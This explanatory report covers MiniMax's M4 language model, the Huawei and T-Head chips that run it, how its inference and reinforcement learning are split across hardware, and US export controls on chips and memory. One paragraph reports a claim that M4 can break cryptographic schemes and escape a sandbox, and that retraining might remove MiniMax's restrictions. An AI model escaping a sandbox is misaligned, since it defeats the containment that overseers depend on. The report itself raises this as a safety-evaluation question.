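# MiniMax M4 on Chinese AI chips under US export controls

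## What are M4, AI accelerators and high-bandwidth memory?

MiniMax M4 is a large language model that the Shanghai company MiniMax launched on 3 December 2026. It produces text one token (a short word or part of a word) at a time. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China. MiniMax announced M4 as a model that makes full use of two Chinese chips, Huawei's Ascend 950DT and the Zhenwu M890 from Alibaba's chip company T-Head.

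Yan Junjie founded MiniMax, which also makes video, image and speech models. Its shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026. Even after M4 caused a jump in the share price, it was still 88% below its peak, according to *MiniMax创始人复盘过去一年* (Liu, 2026), a report on the company's partner day.

M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training that determine what the model produces. It takes in text, images and video, and it can work with one million tokens at once, roughly 700,000 English words. This limit is called its context. For now, people can use M4 only through MiniMax's own services. The company plans to release the weights after internal and outside safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). Park (2026) points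 out in *MiniMax M4 출시*, a summary of the technical report for Korean developers, that nobody outside the company can reproduce the figures for M4's architecture and running efficiency until the weights are released.

M4 is a mixture-of-experts model. In 64 of its 68 layers, a small router picks four of 384 parallel sub-networks, called experts, to process each token of text. Each of these layers also has one expert that every token uses.

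This is why MiniMax gives two sizes for the model, 2.74 trillion parameters in total and 66 billion active per token. Using only about 2.4% of the weights for each token reduces the arithmetic, but the next token may need different experts, so all 2.74 trillion parameters must stay in memory. The company's earlier flagship, M2, had 229.9 billion parameters, with 9.8 billion active, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), so M4 needs roughly twelve times as much memory.

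### Why memory matters as much as arithmetic

An accelerator is a chip specialized for multiplying and adding large grids of numbers, which is most of the work of running a language model. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to the processor in the same package. The two properties of HBM that matter here are its capacity (how much data it holds) and its bandwidth (how fast the processor can read from it).

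If M4's weights are stored in FP8, a format that uses one byte per number, they take up about 2.74 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, has 80 gigabytes of HBM, so it would take 35 H100s to hold the weights alone, and processing users' requests would require more memory.

Suppose a single user is receiving 100 tokens a second. For each token, the chips must read 66 gigabytes of active weights from memory and do about two operations with each weight, a multiplication and an addition. That requires reading 6.6 terabytes per second, about as much as two H100s can read, and doing 13 trillion operations per second, less than 1% of what one H100 can do. The arithmetic units would therefore spend nearly all their time waiting for data from memory.

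Operators partly avoid this by batching, which means running many users' requests together so that the chip fetches each weight once and applies it to all of them. The memory left free by the weights limits how many users they can batch, and each user's conversation takes up more of that memory as it gets longer.

### One long conversation

When a programmer gives a model a code repository of 200,000 tokens and asks it to find a bug, the model works in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it reads the input. It can process thousands of tokens in parallel, so the chip uses each weight it fetches for many tokens, and the limit is usually arithmetic speed. For each token, every layer computes and stores data called keys and values, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. This store is the KV cache.

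The model then generates its answer token by token, a stage called decode. Each new token depends on the one before, so the model cannot generate them in parallel. At every step it uses attention, the mechanism that finds which earlier tokens matter for the next one, to read the KV cache, and then adds an entry for the token it has just generated. If the cache is still there when the programmer asks a follow-up question, the model needs to prefill only the new words. Otherwise, it has to process all 200,000 tokens again.

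The cache gets big. *Minima-KV* (2026), a paper on compressing it, reprints a vendor's figures for one much smaller model. In FP8, that model's weights took 25.15 GiB, and the cache for one million tokens took 30.52 GiB. (A GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte.) At that rate, the cache for the programmer's repository would take about 6 GiB. If the model then runs tests and reads logs until the conversation reaches 600,000 tokens, the cache would take about 18 GiB. Ten conversations of that length would take 183 GiB, about seven times as much as the weights.

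Batching doesn't help with this part, because each user has a different cache. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) derives the limit in terms of how many operations the chip performs for each byte it reads during decode. For short conversations the number is 2b/w, where b is the number of users in the batch and w is the bytes per weight, so doubling the users doubles the work per byte. As conversations lengthen, the number approaches 2g/v, which doesn't depend on the batch size. Here v is the bytes per cached number, and g is how many query heads (the parallel units of attention that do the lookups) share each set of keys and values.

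In Meta's Llama-3-70B, g is 8. With 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, the limit is 8 operations per byte, whereas an H100 needs roughly 300 to keep its arithmetic units busy. At a batch size that would keep them busy if the chip only had to read the weights, it reads more data from the cache than from the weights once conversations are longer than about 1,400 tokens, or a couple of pages of text.

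Memory capacity also limits how many users the chips can serve at once. Another deployment in the same *Minima-KV* comparison had room for 11 sessions of about 32,000 tokens with everything in 16-bit numbers, and for 96 after the vendor compressed both weights and cache. These are the vendor's own figures, and it changed other software at the same time, but the main mechanism is clear, since smaller data leaves room for more users on each chip.

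M4 is meant for long tasks of this kind, working as an agent that calls tools and reads their output for hours. Park explains that each such request uses more HBM the longer it runs, and that a bigger model leaves less HBM available from the start. MiniMax describes HBM capacity as a primary constraint on its research and development, and mentions the "relatively limited HBM resources available domestically". In response, it changed M4's attention so that most of the cache can be stored on solid-state drives. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has been working on the same problem. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) presents a model whose smaller cache reduces demand on both HBM and drives.

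A model that needs dozens of chips also needs fast links between them. In a mixture-of-experts model, the data for each token travels to the chips that hold its experts and back, layer after layer, and over an ordinary data-centre network the accelerators would spend much of their time waiting. A supernode is a group of accelerators, often dozens or hundreds, with links fast enough for them to serve one large model together, pooling their memory and bandwidth. It also lets a manufacturer whose individual chips are weaker than Nvidia's compensate by using more of them, though this takes more hardware and electricity. Eastmoney's *MiniMax发布3T级开源旗舰M4 已在国产芯片超节点上推理部署* (2026) describes M4 as running on supernodes of T-Head's Zhenwu M890 chips.

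### Why a model does not simply move to another chip

Much of the world's AI software was built on CUDA, the programming platform that Nvidia introduced in 2007 for its own chips. The lowest layer of this software consists of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as attention. Engineers tailor kernels closely to a chip's memory sizes and number formats, and compilers turn them into the chip's instructions. The serving software runs above the kernels and groups users' requests into batches, allocates cache space and divides the model among the chips.

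A CUDA kernel will not run on a Huawei accelerator. Engineers have to write or generate an equivalent, and a literal translation is often slow, because chips are good at different things. Huawei's Ascend chips, for instance, have strong overall computing power but are relatively weak at vector operations, according to Chi and Xu (2026), in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, an article in the state-run Global Times. (Vector operations work through a list of numbers element by element, and attention needs some of them as well as the big multiplications.)

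Software tuning matters a lot even on Nvidia's own hardware. Nvidia advertises up to ten times higher throughput for MiniMax's previous large model, M3, on its Blackwell Ultra chips than on the older Hopper generation. It credits both software and hardware for the gain, and expects the same chips to get faster as it improves the kernels.

Several projects try to make it easier to move models between chips. Huawei has contributed a plug-in to vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, and one of Huawei's engineers compared the plug-in to a universal socket. A separate build of M3 for chips from the Chinese maker Hygon uses FlagOS, an open-source software layer from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Chi and Xu report that FlagOS can adapt a new model to 12 chips within a day.

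That may well be true of getting a model to run, but getting it to run fast for thousands of users is a different job. M4 makes that job harder than usual because its attention mechanism is new, and engineers had to write kernels for it on every kind of chip, including Nvidia's. MiniMax can do some of this work when it designs the model. The first of its three listed principles for M4 is that the model should run efficiently on different families of chips.

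### Training, and the inference inside it

So far this section has described inference, which is running a model whose weights stay fixed. Training sets those weights. In pre-training, the model processes a large body of text (29.2 trillion tokens for M2) and predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch, backpropagation works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight should change to improve the predictions. Training is more demanding than inference because the chips must hold intermediate results and running statistics as well as the weights, they need kernels for the backward pass too, and the whole cluster must stay synchronized for weeks.

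Post-training follows. For M4, this has mostly been reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software updates it according to how well it did. Liu reports that Yan said at the partner day that pre-training was largely complete almost two months before the launch, and that the time since had gone mainly into RL.

MiniMax's bug-fixing tasks for M2 illustrate a round of RL. The model receives a real code repository with a known bug, in a sealed-off environment where it can run programs. It reads files, writes a change, runs it, reads the error message and tries something else. Each attempt at the task is called a rollout. Software then checks the repair by running tests that failed before and should now pass, and tests that passed before and should still pass. The computation is the same as in the programmer's long conversation, with prefill, decode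 and a growing KV cache, except that the model interacts with a test environment instead of a person. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, observes that many rollouts start from the same repository and tool history, so a system that keeps the cache for that shared beginning saves much of the prefill.

The training software starts updating the model only after the rollouts have scores. It raises the probability of what worked, lowers the probability of what did not, and sends the new weights to the machines that produce rollouts, which then begin the next round.

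These two jobs can run on different chips, or even different types of chip. Forge, the RL system that MiniMax built for M2, already separated training from inference, and for M4 it coordinates rollouts, training jobs and different kinds of accelerator, according to Leiphone's *中国模型的大规模 RL 终于跑通了*. The same article describes a problem with keeping two copies of the weights. M4's rollouts use FP4, a four-bit format so coarse that rounding can erase a small change to a weight. When that happens, the model that attempts the tasks doesn't receive what the training copy has learned. One of MiniMax's remedies is to round up or down at random, which preserves small changes on average.

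RL and evaluation, both mostly inference, take 30–40% of MiniMax's R&D computing, and MiniMax says this is why it treats efficient inference as no less important than efficient training. A chip that is poor at pre-training, or lacks usable software for it, can therefore still do a large share of the computing needed to make a model.

It also makes the phrase "trained on" ambiguous. Liu (2026), in *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4*, wrote that MiniMax made full use of Chinese chips to train a model of this size. Caixin's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026) describes the work on those chips as inference deployment and optimisation. Both accounts could be true of the same chips, because a Huawei accelerator that only produced rollouts would have run only inference, but its output would still have been used to train M4.

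## Which Chinese chips does M4 run on, and was it trained on them?

MiniMax names two Chinese accelerators that run M4: Huawei's Ascend 950DT and T-Head's Zhenwu M890, the latter in a supernode. MiniMax did not name the chips used to train M4 when it announced the model. The evidence suggests that Chinese chips did some of the inference during reinforcement learning, and that other chips, most likely Nvidia's, did most or all of the pre-training.

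Caixin describes the work on these chips as inference deployment and optimisation. Eastmoney, China Fund News's *逆市拉升，MiniMax一度涨超45%* (2026) and Economic Information Daily's *国产大模型与自主算力基座加速适配* (2026) describe it in almost the same form. The Economic Information Daily article credits MiniMax's official social-media account, so the reports probably all repeat one statement by the company.

That statement is weaker than it may sound, because a company can deploy a model on a chip, tune it and measure its speed, yet still serve most of its customers from other hardware. DeepSeek has gone further by saying that its Ascend software already handles large-scale user traffic for one of its models, according to Economic Information Daily. The reports on M4 don't give the share of its traffic that runs on either Chinese chip.

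The list of two chips may also be incomplete, since MiniMax writes in its launch post that M4 makes full use of domestic chips "including" the 950DT and the M890. None of these reports mentions Cambricon, Moore Threads, MetaX, Hygon or Kunlunxin, the other well-known Chinese makers. Chipmakers often announce support for a model on the day its developer releases the weights, as Huawei did for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Until MiniMax releases M4's weights, other chipmakers can adapt the model only if MiniMax shares it with them privately.

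### The 950DT beside Nvidia's GB300

Huawei announced the 950DT's main specifications in September 2025, when its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, presented a roadmap for the company's AI chips. "DT" stands for decode and training, the two jobs Huawei designed the chip for. A sister chip, the 950PR, has cheaper and slower memory and is meant for prefill and recommendation systems.

The table compares the roadmap's figures with Nvidia's figures for one graphics processor in a GB300 system. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.

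| | Ascend 950DT | GB300, per processor | 950DT as a share of GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM capacity | 144 GB | 288 GB | 50% |
| HBM bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 50% |
| Peak FP8 speed | 1 petaflop | 5 petaflops | 20% |
| Peak FP4 speed | 2 petaflops | 15 petaflops | 13% |
| Release | planned for late 2026 | second half of 2025 | |

MiniMax says that the 950DT has 13% of the GB300's compute, while Leiphone says about 20%. They seem to be using different number formats. Leiphone specifies FP8, and although MiniMax doesn't specify a format, its percentage matches the FP4 numbers above. Both say the 950DT has half the GB300's memory capacity, which suggests that the finished chip matches Huawei's plan.

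The 950DT is much further behind the GB300 in arithmetic than in memory bandwidth. In FP8 it can do 250 operations for each byte it reads from HBM, against 625 for the GB300. Decode is usually limited by memory, so the 950DT is less far behind there than its peak speed would suggest. If bandwidth were the only limit, two 950DTs would match one GB300. Pre-training depends much more on arithmetic, so matching one GB300 would take about five 950DTs, even with equally good software and networking. The 950DT is therefore better suited to producing rollouts than to pre-training, although Huawei sells it for both.

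Memory capacity sets the minimum number of chips needed to run M4. Its weights in FP8 would fill 20 of Huawei's chips or 10 of Nvidia's, leaving no room for even one user's KV cache. In FP4, the weights would fill about half as many.

MiniMax's published ratios and speed figures concern the 950DT alone, so they don't show how well M4 runs on T-Head's M890.

### How the software connects a model to an Ascend chip

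According to Chi and Xu, Huawei engineer Hu Ting said at MiniMax's open day on 6 December that Huawei's vLLM plug-in lets new models run on Ascend chips with "ready-to-use" performance. Hu also compared the plug-in to a universal socket.

The plug-in replaces only the parts of vLLM that depend on the hardware. When vLLM starts, it looks for installed plug-ins. If it finds Huawei's, it uses that plug-in's code to load the weights, allocate memory for the KV cache, compute attention and pass data between chips. The rest of vLLM stays the same, including the parts that receive requests, group them into batches and send back the text. Below the plug-in, an Ascend extension of PyTorch (the standard programming library for neural networks) calls kernels from CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA.

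Huawei has already written the kernels for common operations, so most of the work is done for a model built from them. But M4 has two unusual parts. Its sparse attention, MSA2, reads only selected small blocks of earlier text, so it needs a kernel that can collect scattered pieces of memory without stalling. Its cache system, MFlashKV, has to fetch data from solid-state drives before the chip needs it. The plug-in lets engineers attach code for these parts, but they still have to write it and tune it for the 950DT.

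Hu was speaking about new models in general, so it's unclear from the remark whether MiniMax's own service uses vLLM. Large operators often write their own engines. DeepSeek, for example, built one for Ascend with its own kernels, communication, memory management and scheduling.

### Who can use the Chinese-chip version today

Only MiniMax can currently run M4 on a Chinese chip. Customers use the model through the company's API (directly or via the reseller OpenRouter), its M Plan subscription, or its coding product, MiniMax Code. Outside China, the company charges $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.10 per million output tokens, according to TechNode.

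MiniMax has also set up a public repository for the model. As of 4 December, according to *MiniMax M4 출시*, it held the technical report and a notice that the weights were coming, but not the weights or a licence. The licence will determine whether other companies can offer M4 commercially on their own Huawei or T-Head machines.

To reproduce the results that MiniMax reports for the 950DT, an outside operator would need the Ascend kernels for MSA2 and a working version of MFlashKV as well as the weights. The kernels and MFlashKV would have to come from MiniMax or from someone willing to rewrite them. National Business Daily's *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026) describes another use, in which a bank or manufacturer continues training M4 on its own tasks. Doing that on Chinese chips would require software for updating the weights as well as for running the model.

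Computer security may be one concern in the safety evaluations that must come before the release. TMTPost's *算力围城里的极限工程*, an article labelled as AI-generated, reports that M4 can break several modern cryptographic schemes and escape from a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running programs), and that MiniMax restricted these abilities in the public version. If so, the evaluators have to consider whether people could remove the restrictions by retraining the model once anyone can download it.

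### What is known about pre-training

National Business Daily makes the most direct statement about M4's training. Its 4 December article says that the work on the 950DT and M890 was inference deployment and that M4 was not trained on domestic chips. The article gives no source for this, and according to a note at the end, the newspaper compiled the article from public information.

TMTPost published the same claim in the same Chinese words about an hour later, so it adds no independent support. The wording is also slightly ambiguous, because the verb 完成 can mean either "carry out" or "complete". If it means "carry out", Chinese chips played no part in training, but if it means "complete", they may have been used for some of it.

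MiniMax's own account is vaguer. The company writes in its launch post that it "hit the power wall on multiple chip platforms" across most stages of development, including pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference. A chip hits the power wall when its electrical limit prevents it from running faster, so MiniMax is claiming that it kept its chips very busy.

That sentence would be true if MiniMax had used several makes of chip at every stage, but also if it had pre-trained M4 on Nvidia chips and served it on Huawei's. Even "multiple chip platforms" in pre-training could mean two generations of Nvidia hardware.

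The timing is better evidence about the 950DT. Huawei planned to release the chip in the last quarter of 2026, but by Yan's account, pre-training was largely complete by early October. Pre-training a model of this size takes weeks or months on thousands of chips, so 950DTs can't have done much of it unless Huawei delivered large numbers of them well ahead of schedule.

This argument doesn't rule out older Chinese chips. China Telecom says it trained a much smaller model entirely on Huawei's earlier Ascend 910C, so pre-training on Chinese hardware is possible. But China Telecom announced exactly how many chips it used, and MiniMax had good reason to advertise a similar achievement with a model almost ten times as large. MiniMax published the 950DT's decoding speed to the nearest token per second but didn't name the pre-training hardware. This omission suggests that M4 wasn't pre-trained on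 Chinese chips, though a Chinese company may have other reasons to keep quiet about its chip supply.

MiniMax's history also suggests that M4 was trained on Nvidia chips. In its June 2025 paper on M1, an earlier reasoning model, the company reported that the full RL run took three weeks on 512 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. MiniMax would probably have had its training software working on Nvidia chips first, and moving pre-training to another platform is expensive and risky. However, Ifeng Tech's *闫俊杰复盘MiniMax一年* (2026) reports that MiniMax rebuilt about 80% of its infrastructure over the past year, including its computing clusters and storage.

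Taken together, this makes it likely that National Business Daily is right about pre-training, even though it gives no source.

### Reinforcement learning on mixed chips

The evidence for Chinese chips is stronger in reinforcement learning (RL). MiniMax writes in its launch post that failures in "heterogeneous multi-chip deployments" no longer interrupt RL training. Such failures could interrupt training only if the mixed chips were part of the RL system. MiniMax also writes that the throughput advantage it measured on the 950DT lets it run RL "at massive scale and low cost".

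*Forge*, MiniMax's post about the first version of its RL system, describes three conflicting aims: high throughput, stable training, and the flexibility to train many kinds of agent. That version could train even agents whose internal workings MiniMax could not access.

MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026) describes the system behind M4 as scaling up to models of about three trillion parameters, contexts of one million tokens and clusters of 10,000 accelerators, about twenty times as many chips as M1's RL run used. "Accelerator" can refer to either Nvidia's or Huawei's chips, so the cluster size alone doesn't show who made them.

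There are several ways to divide RL between different makes of chip, and they have different implications for whether Chinese chips "trained" M4.

**Rollouts could run on one make of chip and weight updates on another.** This is the easiest way to divide the work because the two jobs need very different amounts of memory. In FP4, the copy of M4 that attempts tasks takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which would fit on ten 950DTs with little room to spare. Leiphone reports that MiniMax updated most of the weights with an algorithm called Muon. A common setup for Muon needs around 12 bytes per weight: 2 for the working copy, 2 for the gradient (the calculated direction of change), 4 for a more precise master copy and 4 for a running average of past gradients. At that rate, the copy of M4 being trained would need about 33 terabytes, or the memory of about 230 950DTs, before counting the intermediate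 results of the calculation.

Little data also needs to pass between the two groups of chips. The record of a 600,000-token attempt, with each token's identity and probability, is about 5 megabytes. The updated weights, sent back in FP4, could cross a single 400-gigabit network link in about half a minute. But the chips that update the weights must exchange large amounts of data among themselves at every step, so it makes sense to keep them in one cluster and use the same make of chip throughout.

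One difficulty is that two makes of chip will not calculate exactly the same probabilities, because they round numbers and order their sums differently. The training side would then be learning from attempts by a slightly different model. RL systems already face this problem whenever the weights change while rollouts are still running. MiniMax's RL algorithm, CISPO, corrects for it token by token with the ratio

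r = (probability under the model being updated) / (probability under the model that produced the rollout).

If the rollout chip gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the training chip gives it 0.21, r is 1.05 and the token counts for slightly more. If the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.10, r is 5, and CISPO lowers it to a fixed limit so that one odd token can't distort the update. Leiphone describes this as a general remedy for differences between the two copies of the model. The limit should also help with small differences between a Huawei chip and an Nvidia one, although large errors in a kernel would still damage training.

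For RL, MiniMax made 28 specialist versions of M4 from the same starting point, each for its own type of task, and trained them in parallel on several clusters. According to Leiphone, the design allows those clusters to use different accelerators. A cluster of Chinese chips could therefore have trained a whole specialist, including the weight updates. If so, Chinese chips trained part of M4, and National Business Daily's statement is wrong on its stricter reading.

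To combine the specialists, MiniMax had a single student model attempt the tasks and learn from the relevant specialist's scores for each token it wrote. The specialists' weights stay fixed, so they only run inference. Scoring resembles prefill because a specialist can process the student's whole attempt in parallel, and it would suit the 950DT less well than generating the attempts.

MiniMax's use of FP4 for rollouts is slight further evidence that many of them ran on newer chips, though those could have been Nvidia's Blackwell chips, 950DTs or both. Both have circuits for FP4 arithmetic, which Nvidia's older H800 lacks. An older chip can still store weights in FP4 and convert them before each calculation, but this only saves memory and doesn't speed up the arithmetic.

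The timing fits as well, since most of the RL took place after early October, when the first 950DTs were due to arrive.

### Can the different accounts all be true?

Both reports can be right if Chinese chips produced rollouts while other chips updated the weights. National Business Daily would then be right if "training" means only updating the weights, and Liu's launch-day report would be right if it also includes producing rollouts. MiniMax's references to mixed chips would fit both reports. This explanation is an inference from the evidence above, and MiniMax has not stated it.

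The closest description of this arrangement comes from an Ifeng Tech reporter, who writes that MiniMax found a way to keep scaling up RL by deploying and optimising inference on domestic chips. This is the reporter's summary, and it doesn't specify which chips ran M4's own rollouts.

Leiphone makes a bolder claim, that MiniMax's whole training system runs efficiently on Chinese computing power. It supports this with decoding speeds on the 950DT, which measure only inference. Evidence about weight updates would have to come from the backward pass. Leiphone reports that MSA2 speeds up the backward pass compared with the previous attention mechanism, so MiniMax has certainly built software for it. Measuring the backward pass on an Ascend chip would give much better evidence for Leiphone's claim than any decoding speed.

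If Chinese chips did no pre-training, they supplied at most one sixth of the compute for M4's pre-training and RL combined. MiniMax used 20% as much compute for RL as for pre-training, so the share would be one sixth if Chinese chips did all of the RL, and smaller if they only produced rollouts.

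## Which US export controls limit the chips a Chinese AI company can use?

US rules stop Nvidia from selling its current accelerators to Chinese companies in nearly all cases, and since 19 November 2026 they have also restricted renting such chips in other countries. Nvidia may sell the older H200 to China under licence but has stopped shipping it. Other rules limit the memory and machinery that Chinese chipmakers can buy, which makes it harder for Huawei and T-Head to replace Nvidia's chips.

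The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these export controls. Most of them require a licence instead of banning a sale outright, so whether a sale goes ahead often depends on how BIS reviews the application. BIS may apply a "presumption of denial", which means it refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve, or a "case-by-case review", which starts without that presumption.

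### What Nvidia may sell to China

BIS first restricted AI accelerators on 7 October 2022. A chip needed a licence for China if its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes per second and its arithmetic score was at least 4,800. The score is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with links that ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second and a score of 4,992 from 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

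Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the A100's arithmetic speed but links of only 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia also slowed the links of the newer H100 and sold the result in China as the H800.

A year later, BIS dropped the link threshold in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), so slower links no longer exempted a chip. It kept the arithmetic threshold of 4,800 and named the score total processing performance (TPP). It also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more. Without this test, buyers could have combined many small, dense chips to get the same computing power. BIS also extended the licence requirement to chips that companies headquartered in China bought for use elsewhere.

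Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a lower tier of controls begins. Neither test counted memory, and the H20 had 96 gigabytes of HBM with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, more than the H100. With little compute but high memory bandwidth, it was poor for pre-training but good for decode. Huawei later announced the same bandwidth for its 950DT.

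In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it also needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China. In July the government decided to allow sales again, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay it 15% of its H20 revenue from China in return for the licences.

President Trump then announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200, with the US government taking 25%. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed BIS's review policy to match, effective 15 January 2026. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second now get case-by-case review if the exporter meets certain conditions. Chips that reach either limit still face a presumption of denial.

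The table shows where the main chips fall. The TPP figures for the H200, GB300 and 950DT are calculated from the manufacturers' published speeds.

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth | US policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4 TB/s | licence required since April 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4.8 TB/s | case-by-case review |
| Nvidia GB300, per processor | about 60,000 | 8 TB/s | presumption of denial |
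| Huawei Ascend 950DT | about 8,000 | 4 TB/s | Chinese product |

The GB300, which MiniMax compares with the 950DT, exceeds both limits, so MiniMax can't expect to buy it. The H200 has about twice the 950DT's arithmetic performance by this measure, but only 20% more memory bandwidth.

To get a licence to sell the H200 to China, an exporter must certify that the sales won't delay any order from a US customer, and that its total H200 shipments to China and Macau won't exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips before export. This testing also brings chips made in Taiwan into the United States, where a separate 25% tariff applies.

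Under this rule, the exporter must list in its application any remote users of the chips who are in China or have a Chinese parent company, and the buyer must prevent unauthorised access. If MiniMax wanted to rent H200s from a Chinese cloud company that had imported them under the rule, the exporter would have to list MiniMax.

### China's own limits on Nvidia purchases

The US approvals led to few deliveries at first. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

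This was partly because the Chinese government had been discouraging purchases for a year. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. In November 2025, Reuters reported that the government had ordered new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

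China relaxed this policy somewhat in August 2026, when it let ByteDance and Tencent import their first H200s under case-by-case licences. But according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company had to keep most of its US-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. They might be able to keep those chips in Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland but counts as part of China under US export rules.

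On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them in the latest quarter and left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast. At an assumed $30,000 each, those sales would amount to about 80,000 chips, eight times the number of accelerators in the largest cluster MiniMax says it designed Forge V2.0 for.

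As of December 2026, US rules allow Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese buyers, but MiniMax can't count on getting any. AMD's MI325X also qualifies for case-by-case review. A buyer with a US licence still has to satisfy the Chinese authorities.

China's limits help Huawei and T-Head because they give Chinese companies a reason to adapt their software to domestic chips even when Washington would approve a sale. A developer that doesn't know whether both governments will allow next year's order has good reason to make its models run on several kinds of chip.

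### The memory and machines that Huawei and T-Head can buy

Chinese companies can buy accelerators from Huawei and T-Head without a US licence for the sale itself. US controls instead limit the number and quality of the chips the manufacturers can make.

The foreign direct product rules extend US export controls to some goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. In 2020, the United States used such a rule to cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that had been making Huawei's most advanced chips. Huawei has since depended mainly on SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. The October 2022 controls restricted Chinese factories' access to the machines and US expertise they need to make advanced logic and memory chips.

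BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024, with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Exporting an HBM stack to China requires a licence if the stack's bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its area, as every stack then in production did. The rule covers HBM from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the US company Micron. It also restricted more types of chipmaking equipment.

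HBM already packaged with a processor, as in Nvidia's H200, falls under the accelerator rules instead. A Chinese AI company can therefore get foreign HBM inside a licensed Nvidia chip, but a Chinese chipmaker can't readily buy the same memory for its own processors.

Restrictions on HBM are a serious problem for a chip like the 950DT, which needs 144 gigabytes of it. Ten thousand of these chips, enough for one large cluster, would need 1.44 million gigabytes. Huawei's 2025 roadmap lists Huawei-designed memory for the chip, which avoids the need for an import licence, but the equipment controls make it harder to manufacture that memory in large quantities.

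The rules on contract chipmakers, or foundries, also affect T-Head. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a foundry such as TSMC to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre accelerator unless the foundry can show otherwise. BIS wanted to stop Chinese designers from getting accelerators made abroad by describing them as something else.

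The original rule gave three ways to overcome the presumption, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) summarised in an April notice. They involve a chip designer approved by BIS, an approved packaging company, or an authorised designer that meets certain criteria. The November 2026 rule narrowed these options depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

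None of these routes works for a chip that really is an accelerator above the TPP threshold, because the presumption would be correct. T-Head would need a licence to have the chip made in Taiwan, and BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial. T-Head's realistic option is to have it made in mainland China, where it competes with Huawei and others for limited factory capacity.

### Renting chips in other countries

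Until November 2026, a Chinese developer could often avoid the limits on chip sales by renting chips abroad. It sent its data and code over the internet to a data centre in a country such as Malaysia.

This was possible because BIS had said in a 2009 opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. US controls therefore didn't stop data centres from renting computing power to customers in countries that couldn't buy the chips, according to the law firm Wiley (2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. But BIS warned in May 2025 that companies might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer was training a model for military-intelligence or weapons purposes.

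For a while, Chinese companies also had an opening to buy chips for use abroad. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and set limits by country. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, which left it unclear whether Chinese companies' overseas operations still needed licences. About a year later, the Commerce Department said in guidance that they did, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. Data centres could still use and service the chips they already had.

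The new rule on renting took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS describes its purpose in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) as bringing the controls on remote access closer to those on shipping chips. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

The rule still controls only the movement and use of hardware. Morrison Foerster explains that a company needs a licence to export or re-export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million in aggregate TPP. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of those places, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by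 using a subsidiary in Singapore.

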